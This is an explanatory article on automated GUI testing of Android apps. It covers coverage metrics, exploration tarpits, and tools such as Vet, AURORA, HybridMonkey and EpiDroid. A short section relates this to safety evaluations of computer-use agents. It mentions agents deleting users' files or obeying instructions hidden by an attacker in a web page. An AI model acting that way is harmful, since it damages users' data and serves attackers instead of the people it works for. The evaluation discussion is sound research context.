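# Coverage plateaus in automated GUI exploration and what they imply for testing computer-use agents

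## How automated testers explore an app and how their coverage is counted

A GUI tester is a program that explores an app automatically by sending taps, text and other events through the app's graphical interface, as a user would, and recording any crashes. Developers and researchers usually summarise a run with a coverage figure, the share of some stated set of items (screens, methods, lines of code) that the run exercised. Safety evaluations of AI agents that operate computers also rest on a limited number of runs, and in both fields readers want to know what the runs left out. That depends on how the program explores and which set of items coverage is measured against.

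### Apps as activities linked by events

Most of the research concerns Android, partly because its open source code gives researchers access to the operating system as well as the apps. An Android app's user interface consists of *activities*, which are windows that hold widgets such as buttons and text fields. Each activity usually corresponds to one main screen. Developers list the activities in a file called the manifest, and Android will not launch any that are missing from it.

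Events lead from one activity to another. *Fastbot2* (Lv, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. Tapping a headline on the home activity opens the article, tapping the author's name in the article opens the author's page, and tapping the profile photo there opens a live video if there is one. A map of the app is therefore a graph, with activities as points and events as arrows between them.

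Some transitions between screens are hard to find. *Enhancing GUI Exploration Coverage of Android Apps with Deep Link-Integrated Monkey* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) maps a weight-loss app in which the voice settings open only after a tap on the right-most tab, a scroll down the page and a tap on one particular entry. A tester that misses this sequence won't reach the voice settings or any screen that opens only from them.

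### The exploration loop

Nearly every GUI tester repeats the same short cycle until its time or its allowance of events runs out. Gu, Sun and colleagues, in *Practical GUI Testing of Android Applications via Model Abstraction and Refinement*, set it out for testers that build a map of the app as they go:

1. The tester reads the screen. Android's accessibility interface supplies a tree of the widgets on display, with the type, text and position of each and the actions it supports.
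2. It chooses an event from those the widgets allow, such as a tap on the second item of a list.
3. It sends the event to the app and waits for the response.
4. It reads the new screen and compares it with the screens it has stored. A match sends the tester back to a known point on its map. Otherwise it adds a new point, and in either case it draws an arrow from the previous screen.
5. Separate measuring code logs which activities have opened and which parts of the program have run. Gu and colleagues took this reading once a minute.

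The families of testers differ mainly in how they choose the event.

Random testers choose actions without considering what is on the screen. The standard one is Monkey, which ships with Android's developer tools. Google's Android Developers site describes it as a generator of "pseudo-random streams of user events". Monkey skips the first and fourth steps. It taps random coordinates without identifying buttons, so many of its taps do nothing, and it keeps no record of the screens it has visited.

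Model-based testers use the map to choose actions. APE, built by Gu and colleagues, prioritizes actions it has not yet tried, works through one connected region of the map before moving to another, and makes some choices at random.

Fastbot2, ByteDance's own tester, adds reinforcement learning, a method in which a program adjusts its choices according to numerical rewards. It first estimates, from all earlier runs, how often each event has led to each activity:

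P(event → activity) = times the event led to that activity ÷ times the tester executed the event

The score of an event is the sum of these probabilities over the activities that the current run has not yet opened. Suppose only the home activity of Toutiao is open so far. Headlines have led to the article page in 60% of past cases and to another unopened activity in 40%, so a headline scores 1. An author's name has always led to the author's page, so it also scores 1. The remarks button has left the tester on the home page 90% of the time, so it scores 0.1. Fastbot2 converts the scores into odds with an exponential formula. With the setting Lv and colleagues report, it would pick the headline or the author about 43% of the time each and the remarks button about 14%. The score covers only the next step, but the learning component passes credit back along a sequence of events, so a tap that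 opens nothing new can still have a high value if it leads towards unexplored pages.

The newest family of testers uses a large language model, which can read the labels on a screen and guess what the controls do. LLMDroid lets an ordinary automated tester explore, has the model summarise the pages found so far, and then directs the tester towards functions that look unexplored. It calls on the model once exploration begins to level off, according to *EpiDroid* (2026), which describes a later tool and surveys this family. GPTDroid, an earlier design, is slower because it queries the model at every step.

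### What coverage divides by

Three fractions dominate the literature.

Activity coverage = activities opened at least once ÷ activities listed in the app's manifest

Method coverage = methods executed at least once ÷ methods in the app's code

Line coverage = lines executed at least once ÷ executable lines in the app's code

An app's activities are easy to count because its manifest lists them. Counting lines usually requires the source code and a tool such as JaCoCo or Emma, which inserts counters into the program before the test. Researchers who study commercial apps therefore often use activities instead. Akinotcho, Wei and Rubin, in *Mobile Application Coverage*, also chose activities because they wanted to explain by hand why testers had missed particular items, and most of their popular apps contained more than 65,000 methods (named blocks of code that each perform one operation).

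Coverage percentages depend heavily on which units are counted. In *Improving Random Testing via LLM-powered UI Tarpit Escaping for Mobile Apps*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) ran Monkey on 12 apps for three hours at a time and computed five kinds of coverage. In the same runs, Monkey reached 41.9% of classes (groups of methods), 36.3% of activities, 32.8% of methods, 29.9% of lines and 19.8% of branches (the alternative paths at each decision in the code).

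The relationship between coverage measures also varies from app to app. An activity counts as covered as soon as it opens, whatever the tester does there afterwards. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, APE opened 30% of the activities in Google Drive and ran 41% of its methods, but in the budgeting app My Expenses it opened 45% of the activities and ran only 18% of the methods. In an extreme case, *CovAgent* (Minn, Demissie and colleagues, 2026) reports that APE opened four of the five activities in a small alarm clock app but executed 15% of the app's lines.

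An automated tester can even open an app's activities without exploring the app. Stoat, another model-based tester, has a component that starts activities directly with empty requests. Gu and colleagues note that Stoat can reach 100% activity coverage this way on an emulator (a simulated phone), and they left those launches out of their comparison.

When the total number of activities or methods is known, a reader can convert a coverage percentage into the number a tester missed. Google Drive's manifest listed 87 activities and its code contained 55,130 methods, so APE's average run left about 61 activities unopened and about 32,500 methods unexecuted. The manifest for WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, listed 1,988 activities, and the best tester that Xu and colleagues ran on it opened 122, or 6%.

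### When two screens count as the same

Some tools and papers count distinct screens as well as activities, since a single activity can show many different contents. In the fourth step of the loop, the tester checks whether it has seen the current screen before. Two screens are almost never identical in every detail, so the tester's designers have to invent a rule for when to treat them as the same, and the count depends on that rule.

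Gu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two views of a file list in Google Drive. Both contain the same three files: a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document. The user has merely sorted them differently. Stoat and AMOLA, an older tester with several built-in rules, disagree about what is on the display:

| What the rule keeps about each file | Distinct screens | Distinct file actions | Consequence |
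|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Stoat) | 1 | 1 | "Open a file" leads to three different viewers |
| Position only (AMOLA, level 4) | 1 | 3 | "Open the first file" leads to different viewers after sorting |
| Position and name (AMOLA, level 5) | 2 | 6 | Every new sorting order is a new screen |
| Name only | 1 | 3 | Each action leads to one viewer, in any order |

Under the third rule, the number of possible screens grows quickly. Three files can be ordered in six ways and ten files in more than 3.6 million, so a tester that follows this rule could keep finding "new" screens in one folder for as long as it ran. Keeping only the name works best here, but it would fail elsewhere. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *VET* that a tester that compares all text exactly can count a new screen for each character typed into a box.

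Designers have tried many compromises between coarse and fine rules for telling screens apart. *Fully Automated Functional Fuzzing of Android Apps for Detecting Non-crashing Logic Bugs* (2020) distinguishes only between empty and non-empty lists. *RotDroid* (2026) identifies a screen by the name of its activity and the layout of its visible parts, ignoring the clock and the network indicator. APE starts with a coarse rule, refines it during the run when the same action leads to two different screens, and reverts if the refinement splits an old screen into too many new ones.

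Another approach scores how similar two screens are and treats them as the same screen if the score reaches a threshold. Xu and colleagues compared compressed fingerprints of screenshots and tried thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.91 merged pages that were plainly different, and 0.98 separated pages that looked identical to a person. They chose 0.95 after inspecting the results on four apps. Wang and colleagues describe a logical flaw in using a threshold. Screen A can resemble both B and C while B and C do not resemble each other, and when this happens the tester cannot determine which of the two it has returned to.

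Counts of distinct screens from two testers with different rules are therefore not comparable. They also cannot be converted to percentages, because nobody has a complete list of the screens an app could show. Activity coverage avoids both problems because the developers list the app's activities, but it treats everything that happens inside one activity as a single item.

### The shape of a coverage curve

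Researchers usually plot coverage against time. The curve never falls, because an item stays covered once a run has exercised it. It climbs steeply in the first minutes, when almost every tap opens something new, then flattens into a plateau, where further testing adds little or nothing. In a single run, coverage rises in jumps separated by longer and longer flat stretches. Published curves tend to be smoother because they average many runs and often many apps, which can hide a late jump in any one run.

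Coverage often plateaus early. In the tests by Choudhary, Gorla and Orso described below, nearly every tool reached its maximum coverage in the first five to ten minutes of a one-hour run. Newer tools can take longer. In three-hour runs by Xu and colleagues, LLMDroid and GPTDroid leveled off within about an hour, while coverage from the team's own hybrid tool, which calls a language model only when random testing gets stuck, was still rising.

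The height and timing of a coverage plateau depend on the tester as well as the app. One cause is the exploration tarpit, a screen or small group of screens where a tester spends a long time without reaching new functions. Another is that some parts of an app can't be reached through the interface alone, which helps explain why coverage of large apps tends to stall at around 30%. Many teams nevertheless stop testing when coverage stops rising. Akinotcho and colleagues ended each automated run after an hour without new coverage, and their tools spent about 95 minutes per app on average.

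### The 2015 comparison

In *Automated Test Input Generation for Android* (2015), Choudhary, Gorla and Orso ran the best-known early test of whether the more sophisticated families of tools reach more of an app. They gave each tool one hour on each of 68 open source apps that earlier papers had used, and repeated every experiment ten times. They could compare line coverage for six tools.

Two random testers, Monkey and Dynodroid, did best. Dynodroid also sends system events, such as a notice of an incoming text message, and more often selects events that are relevant in many contexts. ACTEve, which analyses the code to find inputs that would reach new parts of it, came next. The three tools that relied on a model or a general exploration framework did markedly worse.

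How the tools' runs were limited partly explains the result. Earlier studies had often given each tool the same number of events, but Choudhary and colleagues gave each the same amount of time because they considered time the scarcer resource. Monkey takes almost no time to choose an event. With the 200-millisecond pause they set between events, it could send up to 18,000 in an hour, while GUIRipper, a model-based tool, spent much of its hour restarting the app. The ranking therefore reflects engineering as well as strategy. It is also based on mostly small apps.

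Coverage also depended on the app. Every tool reached high coverage on a music player with one activity and four buttons, but stayed below 5% on K9mail, an email client that does little until someone enters a working account. The tools covered largely the same lines but triggered largely different failures, so similar coverage did not mean that they had tested the same behaviour.

Later results have narrowed random testing's lead but not ended it. On 15 large apps, Gu and colleagues found that APE opened an average of 39% of activities, against 29% for Monkey. But when Xu and colleagues modified Monkey to target actual widgets, it covered 36.5% of lines, ahead of Fastbot at 34.0%, LLMDroid at 33.9% and GPTDroid at 16.9%. The last two figures are weak evidence of what a current language model could do, because both tools ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the team had to rebuild GPTDroid from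 partial materials. There is firmer evidence that a random tester that needs little compute, acts quickly and targets actual widgets is still a serious baseline.

### From app testers to agents

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out instructions by operating a computer or phone through its interface. It reads the screen, chooses a click or keystroke, and reads the screen again, much as a GUI tester does. A safety evaluation gives the agent tasks in a prepared environment and records whether it does something harmful, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep or obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. In app testing, the tester is separate from the app, so a team that doubts the coverage can use a different tester. An agent is both the explorer and the system under test, because the choices evaluators want to judge also help determine which situations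 the evaluation reaches.

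## How testers get stuck on hard screens and what is lost when they avoid them

An automated tester often stops finding new parts of an app while much of it is still unexplored, because one tap has taken the tester somewhere it cannot easily leave. Wang and colleagues coined the term exploration tarpit for such places and built Vet, a system that finds them in recordings of earlier test runs. Two patterns recur in those recordings. In one, the tester permanently loses access to most of the app. In the other, it gets out only after a long wait and then often returns.

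### A logout in OneNote

The permanent kind of tarpit ruined an hour-long run of APE on OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking app. Wang and colleagues signed in to a test account by hand and then started APE, the model-based tester that prioritizes actions it has not yet tried. The run went as follows:

1. For about two minutes APE explored the main part of the app and opened seven activities.
2. It reached the settings, opened the account page and tapped "Sign Out". A window asked for confirmation.
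3. APE tapped "Cancel" and returned to the account page.
4. The "OK" button in the confirmation window was still on APE's list of untried actions, so it tapped "Sign Out" again and then "OK".
5. OneNote showed its entry screen. APE had no way to produce the account's username and password, so it circled around the login pages for the remaining 58 minutes and opened two more activities.

The run covered 9 of OneNote's 76 activities, or 12%. APE worked as designed. It prioritizes untried actions, which helps on most screens but here led it to the one button that closed off the app. A coverage curve of this run would be almost flat from the second minute on, and someone who saw only the curve might conclude that APE had reached everything it could.

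### A confirmation window in Nike Run Club

Monkey, the random tester, was exploring Nike Run Club normally until it tapped a "START" button. To leave the function that button opens, a user has to press Back and then tap "OK" in a small confirmation window. Monkey taps random coordinates, so it nearly always missed "OK", and any tap outside the window closed it. Monkey then had to press Back again to get another chance.

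Monkey took 22 minutes to produce a sequence of events that got it unstuck. Later in the run, it entered the function again and got stuck for varying lengths of time. Restarting the app would have freed it immediately, but Monkey cannot detect that it is stuck.

### How Vet finds tarpits

Vet records unrestricted runs of a tester, searches the recordings for tarpits, and restricts the tester in later runs. The search uses a different score for each pattern, and a low score signals a tarpit.

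To find slow exits like the one in Nike Run Club, Vet looks for a long stretch of the recording that contains few different screens:

slow-exit score = groups of similar screens in the stretch ÷ screens recorded in the stretch

A stretch with 400 recorded screens of only four kinds would score 0.01. Vet groups two screens together if their only difference is that one has up to three extra elements, and it discards any stretch shorter than ten minutes.

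To find permanent exits like the logout, Vet tries out different moments as the point where the tester cut itself off:

cut-off score = (later screens that also appeared before the cut ÷ all later screens) + 2σ(r − 1) − 1

Here r is the number of distinct screens after the cut divided by the number of distinct screens in roughly the last ten minutes. σ is a standard S-shaped function that equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large inputs, so each half of the score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 screens after a cut had appeared before it, and the tester reached 12 distinct screens after the cut, 10 of them in the last ten minutes. The score is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12. If the cut falls in the middle of normal exploration, with 600 of the 1,000 screens having appeared before it and r = 4, the score is about 1.5. Vet picks the moment with the lowest score and reports it only if the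 tester reached fewer distinct screens afterwards than before.

### What causes tarpits

Wang and colleagues ran APE, Monkey and a third tester, WCTester, on 16 popular commercial apps. Each tester had three one-hour runs per app, which produced 144 recordings. Vet found 131 tarpits in them, at least one for every pairing of tester and app. The tarpits lasted about 27 minutes on average, and the longest lasted more than 59 minutes, or 98.6% of the hour. Multiplying the average by the count gives about 59 hours spent in tarpits, or 41% of the 144 hours recorded. The true share is somewhat lower if the two searches flagged overlapping stretches of the same recording.

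The researchers then inspected all 131 by hand and could explain 96 of them:

| Cause | Tarpits | Testers affected |
|---|---|---|
| The tester logged itself out | 22 | APE 14, Monkey 5, WCTester 3 |
| The tester kept restarting the app or repeating the same actions | 20 | WCTester |
| Other faults in the tester | 17 | APE 13, Monkey 2, WCTester 2 |
| The app stopped responding after a tap on an advertisement | 13 | Monkey 11, APE 2 |
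| The tester switched off the network | 11 | Monkey |
| The exit was hard to find or hit | 8 | Monkey |
| The tester mistook changing text, such as a countdown, for new screens | 5 | WCTester |

Only 8 of the 96 tarpits closely fit the usual sense of "hard screen", a difficulty built into the app. Another 42 came from faults in the testers, and each tester had its own typical way of getting stuck. Monkey can open Android's system controls and turn on airplane mode, which leaves some apps showing only a request to check the connection. APE never did this, but it logged itself out nearly three times as often as Monkey. A screen that traps one tester may therefore not trap another, and a team that runs two different testers has some protection against both sets of faults.

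The 35 unexplained cases matter because Vet acts on them too. Some may be real tarpits with obscure causes, and others are probably false alarms in which the tester spent a long time on a function because it had a lot to explore.

### How much time random testing loses

In 2026 Xu and colleagues measured the problem on a much finer scale. They ran random testing for three hours on each of 12 apps, took a screenshot after every event and counted a tarpit whenever more than eight consecutive screenshots looked alike. In most of the apps, the tester spent nearly half its time in tarpits. The share reached 85.2% in a chess app and was 54.1% in an alarm clock app, where it was spread over 182 tarpits. If those 182 tarpits came from a single three-hour run, the average stay was about 32 seconds, far below Vet's ten-minute minimum.

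The two studies report similar shares of lost time but count quite different things. The finer measure probably also counts some useful testing as lost time. For example, screenshots of a chess game may look alike because the board stays the same, even while the app runs new code for each position.

Xu and colleagues use a page in AntennaPod, a podcast app, to explain why a random tester stays put. The page previews a podcast and has 33 controls. Of these, 32 accept two kinds of action and one accepts six, so the tester has 32 × 2 + 6 = 70 actions to choose from. Only two leave the page: "Subscribe" leads to a new page, and "Back" returns to the previous one. If the tester picks each action with equal probability, then

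P(one event stays on the page) = 68 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.971

P(eight events in a row stay on the page) = (68 ÷ 70)⁸ ≈ 0.793

expected number of events up to and including the exit = 70 ÷ 2 = 35

About four visits in five meet the team's definition of a tarpit. Roughly 36% of visits last longer than 35 events, and 5.5% last longer than 100. A tester that sends five events a second gets through 35 events in seven seconds, but the lost time adds up. Half of the exits lead back to the previous page, from which the tester can enter the tarpit again, and an app can contain many such pages.

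The same page conceals a crash. To trigger it, a tester has to arrive from a list in which it has selected several podcasts, tap "Subscribe", and then press "Back" on the next page, which offers 80 actions. The probability that two random events are exactly these is

1/70 × 1/80 = 1/5,600 ≈ 0.018%

Xu and colleagues report 0.18%, which is ten times too high. Even the corrected figure applies only to the next two events. If the other 68 actions on the preview page change nothing, a tester that keeps going will eventually leave through "Subscribe" on half of its visits. Arriving with several podcasts selected may well be the harder condition to meet, especially because leaving through "Back" cancels the selection.

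### Disabling the entrance

Vet keeps the tester out of a tarpit by identifying the element that the tester used just before the tarpit began and disabling it in later runs, so that tapping it does nothing. In OneNote this would be the "OK" button in the sign-out window. Because a function can be reached in several ways, Vet also restarts the app whenever the tester reaches one of the screens that appeared most often in a slow-exit tarpit.

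To measure the benefit, Wang and colleagues combined the three original runs of each tester on each app with three restricted runs. They compared the methods executed in those six hours with the methods executed in six unrestricted hours. Monkey gained the most, with its average rising 15.3%, from 17,595 methods per app to 20,282. The best settings gave WCTester 11.3% more and APE 4.4% more. These percentages are relative to the unrestricted totals, not to the size of each app. The number of distinct crashes roughly doubled for every tester, from 17 to 35 in APE's case.

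The gains varied widely between apps. With all the restrictions on, Monkey ran about 69% more methods in the weather app AccuWeather and 65% more in the Merriam-Webster dictionary, but only about 1% more in the travel app trivago. In Nike Run Club, blocking the entrance to the longest tarpit added 0.5%, because Monkey still reached the same function by other routes. Blocking the entrances to all the tarpits Vet reported in that app added 8.9%.

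### Working through familiar screens

Khan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aurora*, object that Vet needs a full set of test runs before it can help and that the parts it disables stay unexplored. Their tool, AURORA, tries to get the tester through the screen instead. They found eight familiar designs recurring in the 348 tarpit screens they examined from Vet's recordings: login pages, introductory tours, media players, advertisements, full-screen viewers, forms, web browsers and search pages.

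AURORA runs alongside an ordinary tester and steps in when the same screen has stayed open for ten seconds. A neural network uses the screen's layout and text to rank its possible designs. The network classified 81% of test images correctly. AURORA then follows a prepared routine for the top-ranked design. On a form, for example, it matches each field with a column in a spreadsheet of sample data, so a field labelled "last name" gets an entry from the "surname" column. If the screen does not change, AURORA tries the routines for the next two designs, and after three failures it restarts the app.

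Khan and colleagues combined AURORA with APE and tested the combination on 17 apps. Over three hours, it executed 11.0% more methods on average than APE alone, although it did worse than APE on four of the apps. Over six hours, it executed 19.6% more methods on average than Vet. Gains of around 60% in Spotify, AllTrails and CarMax raised that average, and the median gain over Vet was 6.7%.

AURORA's average lead over Vet was larger on the five apps that were new to the study (32%) than on the other 12 (about 14%). The team had designed AURORA's routines around Vet's recordings, which covered those 12 apps, but the results do not suggest that this explains its lead.

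AURORA did much worse in a later comparison by Xu and colleagues. On their own 12 apps, it covered 24.1% of lines, less than plain Monkey's 29.9%, and triggered only two crashes. They attribute this to its eight fixed designs, which do not cover pages such as AntennaPod's podcast preview. The apps also differed from those in the earlier evaluation, and the team was evaluating a competitor to its own tool. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that AURORA's gains will carry over to any given app.

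### Asking a language model for a way out

Xu and colleagues built HybridMonkey to work without a list of known designs. It taps widgets at random until it detects a tarpit, then sends a language model a list of the visible controls and any escape attempts that have already failed on this page. The model picks one action, and random testing resumes once the screen has changed enough. After ten failures, HybridMonkey presses Back. It also stores successful escapes, and when a nearly identical page reappears, it reuses one 80% of the time instead of querying the model.

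The researchers checked one run per app by hand. The model's suggestions led out of 424 of the 582 genuine tarpits in those runs, or 72.9%. Most of the 158 failures had little to do with reasoning. In 102 of them, the app's descriptions of its controls were missing or incomplete, so the model had to guess. In 30, the model opened a menu or took some other sensible first step, and the random taps that followed undid it. The other 26 required text input, often several linked entries on a login or registration page.

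HybridMonkey covered 43.1% of lines, compared with 36.5% for the same random tester without the model. In a further experiment, the complete tool covered 42.3% of lines, compared with 36.8% without the language model and 37.7% with the model but without the store of past escapes. This suggests that much of the gain came from reusing past escapes, not just from the model's advice, perhaps because a query takes time that the tester could spend tapping. In WeChat, the complete tool raised the average number of activities opened from 116 to 122.

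HybridMonkey can also miss tarpits like the one in OneNote. Its detector looks for a long run of similar screenshots, which a tester never produces while cycling among several pages that look different. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector does not cover such loops, so it could have missed the 58 minutes APE spent among the login pages. Even if it had caught the loop, the model's suggestions tend to fail on login pages that require a username and password.

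Its success rate is also not directly comparable with the 88.8% that Khan and colleagues report for AURORA. They count any routine that changes the screen as a success, whereas Xu and colleagues count a return to the previous page as a success if the tester had nothing left to explore on the current one. Under either definition, some successes free the tester from the difficult page without testing anything beyond it.

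### How avoidance raises the total and hides what it skips

Disabling the entrance to a tarpit lets the tester spend the time it would have lost there on other screens. Total coverage rises as long as those screens yield more than the tarpit did, but the total does not show that the tester could no longer reach part of the app.

A hypothetical app has 1,000 methods, 200 of them in a feature that is hard to exit. In an hour, an unrestricted tester runs 60 of those 200 methods and 240 of the other 800, covering 30% of the app. With the entrance to that feature disabled, the tester runs none of its methods but 320 of the others, covering 32%. The second test looks better by total coverage, even though coverage of the hard-to-exit feature has dropped from 30% to zero.

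How much this matters depends on what lies behind the entrance. An advertisement that opens a web page contains little of the app's own code, so a tester loses almost nothing by skipping it. Keeping APE from signing out of OneNote is also reasonable for most purposes, though a team concerned with security might care a great deal about what happens during and after a logout. But a tester that avoids the "START" button in Nike Run Club probably never records a run, which is the main reason to install the app.

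Vet's evaluation reduces this problem because each of its totals includes three unrestricted runs. The tester did enter the tarpits in those runs, so whatever it covered there still counts. If a team kept the restrictions in place for every later test, it would miss new bugs in the disabled function, even though its coverage figure looked better than before.

Avoiding tarpits can also noticeably reduce coverage. In Spotify, disabling the entrance to WCTester's longest tarpit raised the number of methods it ran by 55%, from 18,897 to 29,298. When Wang and colleagues also applied the restrictions for the shorter tarpits, the number fell to 19,632. One of the shorter tarpits was a false alarm, and its restriction made Vet restart the app whenever a major function appeared. This loss was large enough to show up in the total, but the loss of a smaller function could have gone unnoticed.

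Khan and colleagues give some idea of how much a total can conceal. They counted which methods each approach executed that the other did not:

| App | Run by both | Only by Vet | Only by AURORA | AURORA's lead in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor | 29,973 | 2,041 | 2,227 | 0.6% |
| Walmart | 35,194 | 8,140 | 11,038 | 6.7% |
| WEBTOON | 20,940 | 7,119 | 10,849 | 13.3% |
| Spotify | 19,555 | 363 | 12,556 | 61.2% |

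The totals for Walmart's shopping app differ by less than 7%, but more than a third of the methods that either tool executed ran under only one of them. On average across the 17 apps, 19.6% of the combined methods ran only under AURORA and 6.3% only under Vet. Avoiding tarpits and working through them evidently lead testers to different code. Part of the difference must be chance, since two batches of runs with the same tester would also differ in the methods they execute, and the comparison has no control for this. A list of the elements that a tool disabled, with separate coverage figures for the code behind them, would show what is lost by avoiding tarpits more directly than any total.

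### What language models pass over

A language model can leave parts of an app untested even when nobody tells it to avoid them. Xu and colleagues warn that a model tends to suggest "happy paths", the common ways of using an app, while many bugs lie on unusual ones. In their example, the AntennaPod crash, the model tapped "Subscribe" on the preview page, which got the tester out of the tarpit and met one condition for the crash. But the model seldom selected several podcasts at once, because users rarely do that. Random tapping produced that selection and the "Back" tap that triggered the crash. HybridMonkey therefore gives the model control only until the tester has escaped the tarpit.

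The crash counts support the warning. In runs on the same 12 apps, HybridMonkey triggered 24 distinct crashes, its purely random version triggered 15, and LLMDroid, which relies on the model more heavily, triggered one. LLMDroid covered nearly as many lines as the random version (33.9% against 36.5%), so comparing the two on coverage alone would hide the difference in crashes.

To avoid the delay and expense of constant queries, *LLMDroid* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model only after an existing tester has explored by itself. Xu and colleagues see a weakness in that handover. When coverage stalls, LLMDroid moves to another part of the app, but they argue that many serious crashes lie just beyond the point where progress stopped. It also visits functions one at a time, so it rarely builds up the chain of earlier actions that a deep crash requires. On this account, LLMDroid also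 avoids hard screens, even though it disables nothing. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the makers of a rival tool and rests on a small number of crashes.

*EpiDroid* (2026) points out that testers can also miss code on screens they have already visited. In NewPipe, a video app, a tester can open a video, go to the settings, change the default resolution and open the video again. The second viewing runs 581 instructions and 44 branches that the first did not. LLMDroid never tried this sequence because returning to the player opened no new activity. LLM-Explorer, another tester guided by a language model, had marked the player as explored and did not go back. Both testers missed this code because their rules treat one visit as enough, not because they were stuck.

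EpiDroid adds those return visits. It works from the recording of an earlier run and asks a language model which settings or stored data might affect which pages. It then changes one of them and replays the earlier steps on the affected pages. In an experiment with 20 apps, three testers each explored for 30 minutes, then either continued for another 30 minutes or handed over to EpiDroid. Continuing with LLMDroid added 1.1 percentage points of method coverage, while handing over added 3.2. Averaged over the apps, final coverage was 10% to 28% higher in relative terms with EpiDroid than without it. So ordinary taps in a different order could reach at least some of the code that testers had missed when their coverage plateaued.

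With LLM-Explorer, switching to EpiDroid raised method coverage from 21.5% to 26.8% but lowered activity coverage from 24.3% to 20.0%, because these return visits to old screens left less time to find new ones. A team that measured only activity coverage would have concluded that EpiDroid made the test worse.

*Beyond Static GUI Agent* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MemoDroid, which uses experience from testing one app to test the next. It keeps records of earlier tests, including actions that had no visible effect, were repeated needlessly or caused a crash. When a run shows signs of stagnating, such as more than 60% of recent actions leading back to familiar screens, MemoDroid retrieves its records on a similar function and adds them to the language model's instructions.

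The reported gains are the largest of any tool discussed here. Chen and colleagues filled the memory with tests of 60 apps, then added it to five existing testers and ran each for an hour on each of 30 other apps. Activity coverage rose by between 79% and 96%. For the tester Guardian, it rose from 40% to 77%, and the average number of bugs found per app rose from 1.3 to 2.2. The experiment favoured high coverage in two ways. The researchers wrote scripts to log in to apps that required an account, which removed one of the most common obstacles in advance. The memory also drew on runs of all five testers on all 60 apps, and the one-hour budget excludes that time, which comes to about 300 hours at an hour per run.

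MemoDroid's notes point a tester toward actions that have caused crashes before and away from actions that have achieved nothing. Testers found more bugs with the notes, which suggests that the notes help on the whole. But a button that did nothing in one app, or in one state of an app, may do something important in another, and the coverage figures and bug counts don't measure how often the notes led a tester to skip such a button.

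None of these techniques helps much when most of an app's screens require the right account or hardware. In the EpiDroid experiment, a login wall in the finance app OceanEx limited every combination of tools to covering between 11% and 13% of the app's methods.

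## Why most of a large app stays unreached

A better sequence of taps can't get a tester past OceanEx's login wall. Akinotcho and colleagues tried to measure how much of a large app lies behind such obstacles. They used skilled people as a stand-in for an ideal GUI tester, one that types sensible text, does things in a workable order and detects when it is repeating the same steps. If people couldn't open a screen either, a better automated tester probably couldn't.

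### Two people and two tools

The study covered 103 apps. Sixty-one were open source and came from the collection that Choudhary and colleagues tested in 2015, though the team used the latest versions it could find. The other 42 were popular apps from Google Play's Canadian store, with at least one from every category except games.

One analyst was the paper's first author, and the other was an outside recruit with experience in app development. Each explored every app alone, without looking at its code, while a script displayed the coverage so far. They created new accounts and explored each app both signed out and signed in. The two tools, APE and Fastbot2, also ran twice on each app, and a person signed in before the second run.

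| Apps | Number | Activities per app | Tools | People | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source, not on Google Play | 47 | 6 | 81.5% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Open source, on Google Play, older versions | 10 | 11.3 | 72.9% | 78.9% | 80.3% |
| Open source, on Google Play, 2023 versions | 4 | 58.8 | 47.6% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Popular apps | 42 | 93.1 | 22.4% | 28.4% | 29.6% |

In the popular apps, people opened only six percentage points more of the activities than the tools did. The two analysts' averages differed by less than 0.1 points, and the two tools' averages differed by less than 0.3 points.

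The 29.6% is an average of 42 percentages, so an app with 10 activities counts as much as one with 387. Counting every activity equally gives 997 opened out of 3,911, or 25.5%, which is lower because coverage was worst in some of the largest apps. People and tools together opened 17 of Instagram's 264 activities and 2 of Uber's 128. In Microsoft Teams they opened 8 of 299, because a known bug kept both analysts from creating an account on the phone.

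### What stood in the way

The team examined the code of 11 of the apps, seven of the popular ones and the four open source apps from 2023, to find out why activities stayed unreached. Neither people nor tools had reached 363 of the 621 activities in these apps. For each unreached activity, the team searched the code for the statement that opens it, traced the path back to the screen containing that statement, and noted every condition along the way. This took three to four days per app.

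| Reason | Unreached activities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opens only from another unreached activity | 71 | Later steps of McDonald's ordering process |
| Inconclusive | 62 | Augmented reality code that may not support the test phone |
| Depends on a server | 52 | Pluto TV, a streaming app, shows some content only when its server sends a notification |
| Has an entry point outside the app's main screen | 50 | One McDonald's activity opens from Uber's delivery app |
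| Needs outside equipment or information | 47 | 28 McDonald's activities need valid payment details |
| Has no caller: nothing in the app opens it | 45 | WordPress still contains features that have moved to another app |
| Disabled for this version or user | 40 | McDonald's customer surveys are off in the Canadian version |
| Handles errors | 22 | Pinterest opens one activity only after a crash |
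| Needs particular hardware or software | 18 | Temu, a shopping app, reserves some activities for very high-resolution screens |
| Depends on time or place | 9 | PC Health, a health services app, offers live chat only during set hours |
| Depends on past use | 3 | PC Health asks for a rating after five completed activities |

These categories overlap, so their counts add up to 419 for only 363 activities. Within the "particular hardware or software" row, 10 activities needed certain software and 10 needed certain hardware, but the total is 18 because two needed both. The table also does not show how many more activities a tester could reach by removing one obstacle. Supplying payment details would not open a McDonald's screen that also waits for a server, but it might open several later screens that have no obstacle of their own.

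Many of these obstacles exist only for outsiders. Akinotcho and colleagues were thinking of auditors and app store reviewers, who examine apps that others wrote. McDonald's own testers could use a test payment card, send themselves notifications from the server and switch on the disabled surveys. The 30% figure is therefore closer to a limit on how much of an app outsiders can reach than to a limit on testing in general.

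### Choosing the denominator

If 363 of the 621 activities stayed closed, people and tools opened the other 258:

258 ÷ 621 = 41.5%

The denominator includes the 45 activities with no caller. Most are either obsolete or templates on which developers build other activities, and no user could open them from within the app. Leaving them out gives

258 ÷ (621 − 45) = 258 ÷ 576 = 44.8%

The correction adds only 3.3 points, so dead code explains little of the shortfall across these apps. The correction can matter more in a single app if it also excludes disabled features from the denominator. The McDonald's app has 157 activities, and the testers opened 35 of them (22.3%). The Canadian version disables 29 activities, and excluding those raises coverage to 35 of 128 (27.3%).

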